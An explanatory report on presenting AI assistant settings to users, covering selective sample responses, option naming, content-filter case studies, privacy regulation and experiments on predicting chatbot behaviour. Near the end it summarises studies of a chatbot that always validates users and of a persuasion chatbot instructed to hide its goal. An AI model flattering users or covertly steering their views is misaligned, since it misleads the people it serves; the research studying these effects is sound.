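Deliberately chosen samples can mislead users more than unrepresentative samples drawn by chance. In the invented test of the medicines setting, the assistant gave a dose in 22 of 100 replies under A and 81 of 100 under B. If the company wanted more people to choose A, perhaps because it worried about lawsuits, it could illustrate A with one of the 22 replies that gave a dose and B with one of the 19 that did not. Both samples would be real, but users would wrongly conclude that the assistant gives doses more often under A.

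A company could also do this more subtly. It could print only a question that the assistant answers the same way under both options, which would suggest that the user loses nothing by choosing A. It could make B look reckless by choosing its most abrupt reply, or by cutting a reply off just before the warning about side effects. Generating more replies makes all of this easier. If one reply in twenty has a fault, a tester who draws 59 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a company that draws 59 has the same chance of finding a flattering reply that is equally rare.

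Sample responses can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A designer who wants each style to stand out will tend to pick the most extreme replies, and a cautious manager may remove the awkward ones. The finished page would then exaggerate how much the styles differ and understate how often they go wrong.

A few rules would prevent most of this:

- Choose the prompts before generating any replies. Include ordinary questions on which the options agree, questions on which they differ, and at least one that the assistant refuses under some option.
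- Decide in advance how to pick the replies. The simplest rule is to send each prompt once and print whatever comes back.
- Print whole replies. If they are too long, cut them all by the same rule and let readers open the rest.
- Use the same model and a fresh account for every option, and print the model's name and the date.
- Publish the replies that did not make it onto the page, so that outsiders can check the selection.

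Printing the first reply is honest, but that reply may be unusual. A company could instead draw 20 replies to each prompt and classify them. If 16 give a dose, it would pick one of the 16 at random and print "16 of 20 replies gave a dose" beside it. The sample would then be typical in the way that matters most to the user, although it might still be unusually long or cheerful.

When a setting controls what the assistant withholds or does without asking, users may need to see an extreme reply as well as a typical one. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant act on their email will learn more from the worst thing it did in 1,000 tests than from a typical summary. The company should label it as the worst of 1,000, or users will think it is typical.

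Even with these rules, a company could train its assistant to do well on the published prompts, so outsiders should sometimes choose new ones. Samples, like behaviour lists, also go out of date when the company updates the model. An outdated sample may be harder to spot than an outdated list because it remains a true record of what the assistant once wrote.

### Does seeing the result help people understand a setting?

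There is some experimental evidence that people understand a setting better when they can see its result, but it comes from social media privacy. *Understanding Privacy Settings in Facebook with an Audience View* (Lipford, Besmer and Watson, 2008) compared Facebook's privacy page, then made up of menus and checkboxes, with a mock-up that had a tab for each audience. Each tab showed the profile as that audience, such as friends or strangers, would see it. Sixteen people used both versions to work out who could see what on somebody else's profile.

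Participants gave the right answer 66% of the time with Facebook's page and 94% of the time with the preview. They finished in 4.5 minutes on average with the preview, compared with 7.7 with Facebook's page. On one task, which asked what a person outside the profile's network could find by searching, accuracy rose from 45% to 98%. Several participants felt confident about their wrong answers on that task when using Facebook's page, and none did with the preview.

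This result probably overstates what samples can do for an AI setting. A profile preview shows exactly what a stranger who visits the page will see, whereas a sample response is one of many replies the assistant might have given. The comparison was also slightly unfair to Facebook, as Lipford and colleagues acknowledge, because the real page contained extra information that could distract or confuse people.

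Sample responses, like the preview, do not mark what they leave out. When a profile hid someone's birthday, participants had to search the whole preview page to make sure it was not there. Some went back to a less restricted view to find where the item should have been, then returned to check that spot. The woman with her father's tablets has the same difficulty if she sees only the reply under A. Showing the reply under B beside it helps, but if the replies are long, she may still not notice that A lacks the sentence about interactions. The company could highlight that sentence in B and mark the gap in A. Lipford and colleagues likewise considered making hidden items visible in some form.

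Their participants knew what a birthday was. People have a harder task when the setting depends on a vague word such as "toxic". Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, studied how people understand filters of this kind. They built a simulated feed of 30 comments and interviewed 24 active social media users in eight countries, for about 80 minutes each. Participants tried four ways of filtering the feed while thinking aloud:

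- a switch that removed toxic comments;
- a word filter, for which they supplied the words;
- a five-level slider based on how toxic a comment was;
- a five-level slider based on how much of the toxic content to remove.

The researchers also made a second version of the slider for degree of toxicity, which showed examples of comments the filter would remove beside each level. This is close to a menu with sample responses, except that the samples come from other people's posts.

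Participants generally understood the word filter, but they found "toxicity" ambiguous and subjective. They also had trouble with more specific words. When Jhaver and colleagues showed them Bleep, Intel's tool for filtering abuse out of voice chat in games, two couldn't tell what counted as "name-calling", even with a short description beside the label. Another wondered what would happen to a comment that fell into two categories if she wanted to hide only one. People also wanted to know how each slider level differed from the next. One man saw the filter remove one insult and keep another, and didn't understand why the first was worse.

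Many participants found the example comments helpful for understanding what the filter did, especially where nothing explained the terms. Two who had struggled with the levels of toxicity could tell from the examples what each level would exclude. Examples also let people notice that they had misunderstood the filter. Many wanted to teach the filter with their own examples, which is a different use from describing an option.

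Three other participants said that examples alone often gave them too little information to infer what changed from one level to the next. One woman pointed out that people have to read what they are trying to avoid, and she would have preferred to see the criteria. Her objection would apply to examples for a setting that controls insults or sexual content, but not to examples about a dose of ibuprofen.

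Jhaver and colleagues took the comments in the feed from Kumar and colleagues' dataset and kept only those whose five ratings differed by no more than one point, so the comments should have been fairly easy to sort. Some participants still could not tell neighbouring levels apart, though the researchers accept that their slider design may be partly to blame. On a real platform, where people disagree more about the comments, a few examples would probably do even less to show how the levels differ.

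The study recorded what people said about examples, but didn't test whether the examples helped them predict the filter's behaviour. Like the Facebook preview, an example of a removed comment can also show exactly what the filter does, whereas a sample response can't show exactly what an assistant setting does.

If examples can't fully explain levels of severity, a company could drop the levels and name the kinds of content instead. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 23 disabled social media users about filters for ableist speech, meaning speech that demeans disabled people. In eight focus groups, participants looked at drawings of hypothetical filters. Some had a single switch or slider for "ableism", while others had a separate control for each kind of ableist speech, such as slurs or accusations of faking a disability.

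Most participants preferred the separate kinds because they could see more clearly what the filter would remove. Their reasons had little to do with severity. One person found patronising comments more exhausting than open hate speech, because he could block hateful people but felt obliged to educate patronising ones. A slider from mild to severe could not have matched his preference. Another participant said the phrase "mildly ableist" was like asking someone who had been hit in the face whether it was only a mild punch.

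This is evidence in favour of a list, but participants in the study by Heung and colleagues did not think a list was enough. They doubted that an AI filter could tell a slur from a word that disabled people have reclaimed. Some wanted to check what the filter was removing, and one asked for a "test button". These participants wanted a list to help them choose the setting and samples to check whether they could trust the filter.

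Most focus group participants also liked having a warning in front of a hateful comment, with a button to reveal the comment, and some wanted the warning to name the type of ableism. A settings page could hide unpleasant samples in the same way, behind a warning such as "This reply contains a crude insult". But most participants admitted that they would be too curious not to press the button, and one guessed that she would press it about 80% of the time.

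### Samples from the user's own prompt

A "test button" for an AI setting could let users type a question and read the reply under each option. The company could not pick a convenient prompt in advance or discard replies it disliked. The woman could ask about her father's actual tablets and see whether the reply under A mentions the interaction. If the test used her own account, the replies would also reflect her saved memories and instructions, unlike fixed samples.

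But she would still see only one possible response from each option unless she asked again, and she could test only the questions she thought of. She might also have to enter private medical details before deciding how she wants the assistant to handle them. Fixed samples don't require those details, and they let everyone examine the same evidence. A company could offer both, with a fixed set for comparing the options and a box below it where users can try their own questions.

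There is also some reason to expect personal samples to affect people's choices more strongly. Harbach, Hettig and colleagues (2014), in *Using personal examples to improve risk communication for security & privacy decisions*, tested personal examples in Android permission dialogs. Before someone installed an app, the phone showed them some of their own private information that the app would be able to access. In two experiments, people made more privacy-conscious choices when they saw these examples. The examples also provoked negative feelings, which made people pay more attention.

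A more cautious choice is not necessarily a more informed one. Someone who did not mind sharing their photos with an app might turn it down because seeing those photos on the screen startled them. Harbach and colleagues were trying to warn people about a risk, so a little alarm suited their purpose. A settings menu, however, should help people choose either option, and a sample showing a curt refusal to answer a question about a user's own father could push people towards B more strongly than the rate of such refusals justifies. Patients' stories in medical decision aids raise the same worry, since one moving account of a recovery may influence a reader more than the share of patients who recover.

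### When replies look better than the rates

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing samples with rates for an AI assistant. It is about what happens when users tell an AI model that they are autistic. Telling the model this resembles changing a setting, because saving it in an assistant's memory may change the assistant's advice in every later conversation.

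To measure the effect, the researchers first gave six models everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest, and collected 345,000 replies. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and dates. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which advised declining a social invitation in 74.4% of replies when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when they did not.

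Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic adults. Each participant saw three bar charts of such rates, with a model's explanation of one of its answers. They then read three pairs of full replies side by side, each pair with one reply written with the disclosure and one without.

Participants often judged the full replies more favourably than the charts. One thought the replies were "definitely more helpful than harmful", but that the charts had begun to reveal the models' biases. The explanations had a similar effect. One woman had assumed from a chart that the AI's reasoning was condescending, but changed her mind when she read that it was concerned about the autistic person's comfort.

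It isn't clear which impression was more accurate. A bar chart doesn't show the reasons for the advice, so readers may assume the worst, and some participants did value cautious advice that could protect them from burnout. But a considerate explanation can make a model's tendency to advise people to stay at home look like a response to one person's needs. Someone who reads only that reply can't tell that the model would have given most autistic users the same advice.

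Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the largest effect in the study, a randomly drawn pair of samples would fail to show it more than a third of the time. Suppose a user asks about an invitation once with the disclosure and once without it, and the two replies vary independently. The chance that only the reply with the disclosure advises declining is 0.744 × 0.845, or about 63%. In about 33% of pairs, both replies would give the same advice, and in the remaining 4% they would differ in the wrong direction.

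The interviews don't prove that full replies make people too lenient. There were only 11 participants, and all of them saw the charts before the replies. The charts came from questions that forced the model to pick one of two answers, while the replies were free-form advice, partly on other questions. The researchers also chose the examples by hand. A better test would show one group the rates and another group randomly drawn replies to the same questions, then ask both groups to predict what the model would do next.

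The participants saw value in comparing several replies, and some were uneasy about relying on a single one. One advised other autistic people to ask the same question with and without the disclosure and compare the answers. Wohn and colleagues suggest that an assistant could explain its advice and show users how its possible replies are distributed. A company could do something similar for a setting by printing the behaviour rate above each pair of samples. A user who liked a kind reply about resting at home would then also see that the assistant gives this advice three times out of four.

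## Can the name of an option be neutral?

A menu with full behaviour lists and sample responses still needs names, so that users can tell which description belongs to which option. "Medicines A" is less evaluative than "Safe", but people have associations even with letters. Designers add more associations when they choose the order, colours and default option.

| Kind of name | In the medicines setting | What a user may still infer |
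|---|---|---|
| Letters | A, B | A comes first, and is the better mark at school |
| Numbers | 1, 2 | 2 is more of something, or 1 is the best |
| Colours | Green, Red | Green is safe and red is dangerous |
| Arbitrary words | Maple, Harbour | Depends on the word; a harbour sounds sheltered |
| Names of the action | Leave out doses, Give doses | Nothing else changes |
| Names of the status | Standard, Default | Most people use it, or the company recommends it |

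### Order, defaults and colours

Even when options have neutral names, their order may influence which one people choose. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) examined elections in Ohio, where officials rotated the order of candidates between precincts. Order affected the vote in 48% of 118 races, and candidates gained 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. The effect was stronger when voters had less information, for example when the ballot did not show parties. This is a reason to worry about bare letters in particular, since they tell users nothing about the options. A company could vary the order of A and B between users, as long as each letter always refers to the same behaviour.

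Which option a setting starts on probably matters more than what the option is called. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. The experiment didn't test the word "default", but using that word shows people which option is the default. "New accounts start on A" gives the same information and sounds less like a recommendation.

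Colours carry meanings from traffic lights. In *Does Green Mean Healthy?*, Schuldt (2013) showed 93 students a chocolate bar with either a green or a red calorie label. Students who saw the green label judged the bar healthier, although the calorie count was the same.

These experiments on ballots, organ donation and food show that order, defaults and colours can influence people, but not how much they would influence someone who has a behaviour list to read.

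A company can test its names cheaply by showing 100 people the words "Maple" and "Harbour", in random order and without descriptions, and asking which sounds safer. If neither word suggests safety, between 40 and 60 people will pick "Harbour" in about 96% of tests. If 70 people pick it, the company should find another word. The company would have to ask separately about other qualities, since a name that doesn't sound safe might still sound clever or expensive.

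### The cost of a name that means nothing

Users have to learn a neutral name, and they may forget it. McWeeny, Young and colleagues (1987), in *Putting names to faces*, taught people the surnames and occupations of strangers. People remembered the occupations better, even when the same word was used for both. For example, they found it easier to recall that a man was a baker than that his name was Baker. Similarly, a user who chose "Medicines B" may remember months later that she wanted the assistant to give doses, but not which letter she chose.

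The description therefore has to appear wherever the name does, and a phone app may not have room for it. Letters can also confuse people when several settings use them. Someone who likes "Medicines A" may assume that "Politics A" is the matching choice. A friend who recommends "B" may be using another company's assistant, where B does the opposite.

Naming an option after the action it changes avoids most of this, but only when the setting changes one main behaviour. Even then, "No doses" would be a false name for A, because the assistant still gives some doses under that option. "Fewer doses" would be true, but a user could take it to mean smaller doses.

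### PICS and RSACi: numbers tied to written definitions

In the 1990s, engineers tried to separate description from judgement across the web. *PICS* (Resnick and Miller, 1996) sets out the Platform for Internet Content Selection, a common format for labels on web pages. Any organisation could start a rating service, choose what to rate and write a definition for each level. The label on a page held little more than numbers, such as 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. A parent's software looked up the definitions, showed them beside a slider and blocked any page above the level the parent had picked. The service could translate its definitions without relabelling any pages.

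One of the main rating services was RSACi, from the Recreational Software Advisory Council. According to the American Journalism Review, the industry set up the council in 1994 to rate video games, its backers came to include IBM, Disney and Microsoft, and it extended its work to the web in 1996. A site's owner filled in a form about sex, nudity, violence and offensive language, and received a tag that software could read but visitors could not see. The council promised parents "objective, descriptive information" (quoted by Martin in *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship*).

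Resnick and Miller called PICS "values-neutral" because it could carry anybody's ratings, including openly moral ones. RSACi's backers made a bigger claim, that the ratings themselves were objective. But according to Lasica's *The Censor Police*, level 2 for language allowed "moderate expletives", and somebody has to decide which expletives are moderate. The choice of the four categories was a judgement too, since none of them helped a parent who worried mainly about advertising.

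Stricter definitions would have reduced the first problem but made the ratings less nuanced. The encyclopedia article *Ratings for Video Games, Software, and the Internet* gives the example of a descriptive rule that assigns the same rating to every site showing a bare female breast, whether the site is a guide to breast cancer or pornography. Raters could instead judge whether the nudity is erotic, but then they would disagree about what "erotic" means. Weinberg (1996), in *Rating the Net*, argued that a service rating a large number of sites cannot achieve both consistency and nuance. Behaviour lists involve the same trade-off. "Gives a dose" is easy to check, but it covers both ibuprofen and morphine.

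Some critics objected to all labelling. *Internet Content Rating and Labelling Systems*, by Electronic Frontiers Australia, quotes an American Library Association statement that calls labelling "a censor's tool". This objection applies less when people choose how their own assistant behaves, but it still applies when a school or employer locks the setting for everyone.

RSACi tags never spread to most of the web, probably partly because site owners did the work of rating while parents got most of the benefit. The system also needed wide coverage to be useful, since parents had to either block all unrated pages and lose most of the web, or allow them and filter very little. Weinberg warned that blocking unrated pages would most harm people who were not publishing commercially for a mass audience. The World Wide Web Consortium, which had developed PICS, later replaced it with another standard.

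An AI company doesn't have this coverage problem, because it names and defines only a handful of its own options. So RSACi's failure is not much evidence against numbered options. The criticisms of RSACi's definitions are more relevant.

### Tor Browser: from "Low" to "Standard"

Tor Browser's developers left an unusually full record of an argument about names. The browser hides users' identities by routing their traffic through a network of volunteers' computers. Its security setting turns off website features that attackers can exploit, which stops some sites from working. The setting once had four levels, from "Low" to "High". The developers wanted more people to use the higher levels, but started everyone on "Low" so that newcomers would not think the browser was broken, according to Tor Project's *Tor Browser*.

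Tor Browser's default security level was called "Low", which worried people, who asked why a browser built for security had low security by default. The name was also inaccurate because Tor on "Low" was still much safer than another browser, according to Tor Project's *Security slider makeover for mobile*. The design team cut the levels to three, named them "Standard", "Safer" and "Safest", and put short behaviour lists under the last two. For instance, "Safer" disables JavaScript, the code behind many interactive features, on sites without an encrypted connection, while "Safest" disables it everywhere by default.

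Two researchers tried the design on 14 people, 12 of them computer science students in India. Six said they would move to "Safer" and five would stay where they were. Most had no good reason for using the higher levels, and some chose "Safer" only because of the word. "Safest" put people off because they associated it with paranoia or the dark web. One participant giggled and said they did not expect to need that much safety.

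The names also misled people about what the setting did. One participant thought that the levels controlled anonymity and that under "Standard" anyone could "know anything about us", but Tor routes traffic through its network at every level. Another had read the lists and still could not tell "Safer" from "Safest", because both seemed to disable JavaScript.

This is the most direct evidence here that an evaluative label can change what people choose, even with a behaviour list underneath. The evidence is weak because the study had few participants and no second group that saw the same lists under other names. Participants also described what they would do, and most people find browser security harder to observe than an assistant's replies.

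*Security slider usability testing results* (Lee, 2017) started a discussion on the project's mailing list. Paul Syverson suggested "Mostly Harmless", "Basic" and "Minimal", so that nobody would avoid a level because it sounded paranoid. Lee, who had worked on the new design, liked that these names did not promise safety, which the project could not guarantee. She thought it might be more correct to tell people which features they would lose. Another correspondent complained that "Safer" and "Safest" sounded almost the same, and a third proposed a motorcycle, a car and a tank.

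In 2018 the developers were still considering alternatives. In *Improve user understanding and user control by clarifying Tor Browser's security features*, arthuredelstein (2018) relayed a suggestion to use "strict, stricter, strictest" and to replace "security slider" with "feature filter", but preferred to keep "safe". None of these replaced the 2017 names, which remain in Tor Project's *Adjusting security levels in Tor Browser to balance privacy and usability*.

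They had difficulty because stronger protection can stop websites from working. A name based on the protection makes the highest level attractive, while "Minimal" draws attention to the loss. Neither name is neutral, and one that covered both the protection and the loss would be close to a description. The medicines setting involves a similar trade-off.

### Numbers on Twitch

Twitch, a live video site, has a filter called AutoMod that holds chat messages until a moderator approves them. Streamers choose one of four levels, which set how aggressively AutoMod holds messages in four categories, according to Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016). The original categories were identity, sexual language, aggressive speech and profanity. Twitch's developer guide also includes level 0, which means no filtering, and describes level 4 as the strongest.

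The numbers show the correct order of the levels, but streamers can't tell from them which messages the filter would hold at level 3 and not at level 2, or whether the steps are equal. Streamers also have to learn the direction of the scale. A parent who set RSACi to 4 let the most through, while a streamer who sets AutoMod to 4 lets the least through.

A single number, like a single slider for "ableism", can't express a preference that differs between categories. Streamers asked for finer control, and Petrocelli (2017) announced that Twitch was adding lists of blocked and permitted terms alongside the levels. A numbered AI setting would have the same weakness if it changed several behaviours at once.

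### Actions on Google and Instagram

Google's SafeSearch has three options with plain names, "Filter", "Blur" and "Off", but the name of the setting is evaluative. A user who picks "Off" is turning off something called safe. Google's help page adds to the evaluation with the title "Make Google Search safer with SafeSearch" and a promise to block "inappropriate content". A company that gives its options neutral names also has to check the heading above them.

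The action names also leave out which content they apply to. "Blur" mainly obscures images and may let explicit text and links through, according to Android Authority. Google's help page describes "Filter" as blocking all explicit results, but Google's *Fix problems with SafeSearch* lists exceptions, including explicit material with significant artistic, educational or scientific value. Many parents would probably agree with that exception, but they could not guess it from the word "Filter".

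Instagram stopped naming its sensitive-content options after actions. The original options, announced in Meta's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021), were "Allow", "Limit" and "Limit Even More", with "Limit" as the default. About a year later the company renamed them "More", "Standard" and "Less" to "help explain what each option does", according to Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control*. The new names make the order clearer, and "More" is less likely than "Allow" to suggest that Instagram has no limits. But users still have to find out what counts as sensitive and how much of it "Standard" lets through.

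The option called "Standard" was not the default for every user. Meta's *Limiting your Child's Exposure to Potentially Sensitive Content* (2024) explains that teenagers could choose only "Standard" or "Less", and that new users under 16 started on "Less". For those new users, "Standard" was the more permissive option.

Renaming an option can also cause confusion if the old name remains in the documentation. Instagram updated its launch announcement with the new names but missed one sentence, so *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* still says that people under 18 can't use "Allow", an option no longer on the menu.

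### Separate identifiers on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky separates the name that software uses for a moderation label from the name that people read. Moderation services attach these labels to posts, and users decide whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning or ignore the label. Each label has a fixed identifier, a readable name and description in one or more languages, and a set of effects. *Creating a Labeler*, part of the documentation for AT Protocol, the open system that Bluesky runs on, gives the example of a label with the identifier "spider", which users see as "Spider Warning".

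The service also chooses how alarming the label looks. According to AT Protocol's *Labels*, the "alert" setting produces a "danger" warning and "inform" produces a "neutral" one. A service could rename "Spider Warning" to "Spiders" and switch the setting to "inform" without changing the label's identifier.

This structure lets services add a description, but doesn't ensure that the description is useful. For example, Bluesky's *Moderation API* gives the sample label "rude" the description "Not keeping things civil", so a user who wonders what counts as rude gets another evaluative phrase.

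Fixed identifiers could also help on an AI menu. "Medicines A" can never become false, so it gives users no hint that an update has changed the behaviour. A company could keep "Medicines A" on the menu and attach an identifier such as "medicines-a-2026-10" to the behaviour list, the sample responses and the test results. Issuing a new identifier whenever the behaviour changed would let users and auditors tell which version a description covers.

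### What regulators ask of wording

Regulators have written rules about how companies word the choices they offer users, mainly to protect privacy. In February 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on deceptive design patterns in social media. The guidelines warn against "emotional steering", in which a platform uses words or images to make users feel safe about one choice, or scared or guilty about another. They also warn against ambiguous wording that leaves users unsure what will happen to their data. Privacy options named "Safe" and "Unfiltered" on a social network could go against both warnings.

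California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means that a business may not make the path to the more private option longer or harder than the path to the less private one. Offering "Accept All" beside "More Information" is not allowed, but "Accept All" beside "Decline All" is, if neither button is more prominent. The regulations also prohibit confusing language and designs that interfere with a person's ability to choose. But the symmetry requirement mostly concerns effort and prominence, so two equally large buttons called "Safe" and "Unfiltered" might satisfy it.

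The European guidelines interpret data protection law for social media platforms, and California's requirement applies to privacy requests and consent, so neither covers a setting merely because it belongs to an AI assistant. The medicines setting changes only what the assistant writes, so it would normally fall outside both. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" comes closer to being covered, because it affects when ChatGPT uses health data without asking. ChatGPT is not a social network, but in the EU OpenAI must still meet general duties of fairness and transparency when it processes personal data. In California, coverage would depend largely on whether OpenAI treats the choice as consent. For settings that involve no such data, a challenge to the word "safe" would more likely rest on general consumer law against misleading claims.

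## Do people choose better when a setting is described more fully?

Users could pick an option that does something they don't want, even if the company followed every rule about wording. To find out whether a fuller description would help, researchers need a way to tell good choices from bad ones without deciding what users should want.

### Measuring an informed choice

Researchers have to measure prediction and fit, the two parts of an informed choice, separately.

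Testers can measure how well people predict the assistant's behaviour by showing them the menu and some new questions, asking what the assistant would do under each option, and comparing the answers with what it does. Nobody will score 100%. In the invented test of the medicines setting, the assistant gave a dose in 22% of replies under A and 81% under B. Someone who knew both rates would do best to guess "no dose" every time under A and "a dose" every time under B, and would be right about 80% of the time. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, so a score of 65% is about halfway between knowing nothing and knowing the rates.

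To measure fit, testers can ask people what they want and then check whether they pick the option that provides it. They should ask before showing the menu, because people may adjust their stated preferences to match a choice they have just made. Choices can also fit even if nobody reads the descriptions. If 80% of users want doses and everyone stays on B, which provides them, because it is the default, 80% of the choices fit.

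Testers also need both measurements from the same people. If 60% of users predict well and 70% pick an option that fits, the share who do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Medical researchers often use a combined measure that covers a patient's knowledge, attitude and decision. Under this measure, a patient who understands a screening test and dislikes the idea makes an informed choice only if they decline it.

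Fit is a useful measure only if people can say what they want. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 comparisons between situations in which an AI might help them draft something. Their choices depended most on the effort of writing and hardly at all on urgency, yet they ranked urgency first when describing their preferences. Predictions based on those descriptions were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on behaviour. The gap is small and the situations were imaginary, but the result is a reason to ask users which of two concrete replies they would rather receive, instead of whether they value caution.

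Later regret and switching are the hardest measures to interpret. Users who never regret or change their choice may be content, but they may also have forgotten the setting or never noticed what it leaves out. Testers could address this by showing users replies to some of their own past questions under both options, then asking whether they would still make the same choice.

### Trust and satisfaction

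Asking users whether they trust an assistant or like its settings page doesn't show whether they understand the settings, though it is much easier than testing their understanding. A good description should sometimes reduce trust. For example, someone who learns that "Medicines A" leaves out interactions should rely on it less for questions about them.

Trust can also make mistakes harder to discover. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined when people who could use a chatbot to answer questions also consulted other sources. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to use the one provided and less likely to visit other sources, whether AI or not. People turned to non-AI sources more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. A settings page that increases trust without improving predictions could therefore leave users worse off.

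What people read may also barely affect their trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants gave 378 ratings of AI advice shown with different disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw, although they said the disclaimers had influenced them moderately.

### The Neural Transparency experiment

In November 2025, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab tested how well people could predict the behaviour of a chatbot they had set up themselves (*Neural Transparency*). They asked 80 adults in the United States to write instructions for an AI companion that would offer emotional support in difficult times. Writing instructions gives people more freedom than picking an option from a menu, but in both cases it is hard to work out from a few words how the assistant will behave.

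Before chatting, participants predicted eight traits of their companion on scales from 0 to 10 between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. Then 42 participants saw a chart of the traits that the researchers' software predicted, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their companion and could go back to rewrite the instructions.

The software did not read the companion's replies. It used activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. For each trait, the researchers generated 400 replies, half under instructions to show the trait and half under instructions to show its opposite. They discarded replies that failed to do so, averaged the activations for each half and subtracted one average from the other. The result,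 **b**, is a direction in the model's activations that runs from, say, unempathetic to empathetic. The score for a participant's instructions was

*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

where **a** is the activations at the last token, or word fragment, of the instructions. The score measures how far **a** extends in the direction of **b**. The researchers rescaled it so that 1 and −1 were the most extreme scores they obtained from instructions written to maximise the trait or its opposite. They then treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, which gave 16. They dropped "toxic" because no participant's companion scored above zero on it.

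The predictions differed reliably from the scores for 11 of the remaining 15 traits. In the table, *d* is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the errors, so a *d* of 1 indicates a large and fairly consistent error.

| Participants' predictions | Traits |
|---|---|
| Too high | Encouraging (*d* = 1.19), casual (1.06), honest (1.06), funny (1.04), factual (0.98), empathetic (0.74), antisocial (0.23) |
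| Too low | Serious (−1.82), sycophantic (−0.42), formal (−0.35), respectful (a small error) |
| No reliable error | Unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

Karny and colleagues interpret this pattern as an optimism bias, since people expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the software's scores indicated. The small errors don't fit that explanation, because participants also expected their companions to be more antisocial and less respectful than the scores indicated. Their predictions still correlated with the scores on all 15 traits. People whose instructions scored higher for empathy, for example, generally expected more of it, though they were worse at judging how much to expect.

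It is less clear whether the participants or the scores were wrong. Karny and colleagues call the scores the "actual" traits, but the scores are taken from inside a model, not from what it wrote. To check them, the researchers had another model write instructions that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the scales, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. None of these checks compared the scores with what the participants' companions wrote in conversation.

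The scale could have produced some of the errors. Participants probably treated 5 as the midpoint between honest and sycophantic, but the formula does not guarantee that a score of zero is that midpoint. Shorter instructions also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to a finer scale may have made the predictions look too extreme. The count of 11 also partly counts the same errors twice, because "honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of one scale.

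Participants liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the other group (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58) and ended up with similar companions. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The groups were small, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was fairly large, at about 0.63 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a modest benefit.

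People who saw the chart trusted their companion more than those who didn't (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13). Karny and colleagues suggest that seeing how their instructions affected the model made people more comfortable with it. But the change in trust from start to end did not differ reliably between the two groups, so the group with the chart may have been slightly more trusting before seeing it. The difference in trust scores is also only just significant (*p* = 0.042) and was one of several comparisons.

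Participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart. Afterwards, the researchers asked how confident they were but did not ask them to predict again. The experiment therefore suggests that people need help predicting an assistant's behaviour, but it did not test whether the chart helps.

The chart was also a poor example of an operational description, because it didn't show participants what the companion would do differently. It put traits such as "honest" in a green sector and traits such as "toxic" in a red one, and participants could point to any trait for a short definition and a percentage. One participant who had asked for honesty noticed that the chart gave it little weight, and then received false information from the bot. A useful preview would support that kind of prediction, though this is only one anecdote.

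### Two larger experiments from 2026

In two 2026 experiments, researchers told people how a chatbot would behave and measured what happened when those people used it. Neither experiment offered a choice between options, but both had far more participants than the MIT study.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always treated them as right. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

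The last two banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. But they made little difference to how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how unwilling they were to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The banners reduced people's trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and their belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which is not much less. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. They compared each of these two banners with no label on belief and on willingness to make amends, and only one of the four comparisons met that standard. The banners may have had a small effect on influence that the study could not establish.

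Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a more specific description of a chatbot had a larger effect than a general label. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on one of 60 issues. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, support rose by almost the same amount, 13.1 points. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

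The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The longer disclosure gave people information they could not easily have guessed. It also described what this chatbot would do in this conversation, whereas the sycophancy banner described what a chatbot "may" do. That might explain why the disclosure worked better than the banner, but the studies also differed in topic and outcome. People may find it easier to discount an argument about a policy than reassurance about their own behaviour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered, since everyone in that group saw all of it.

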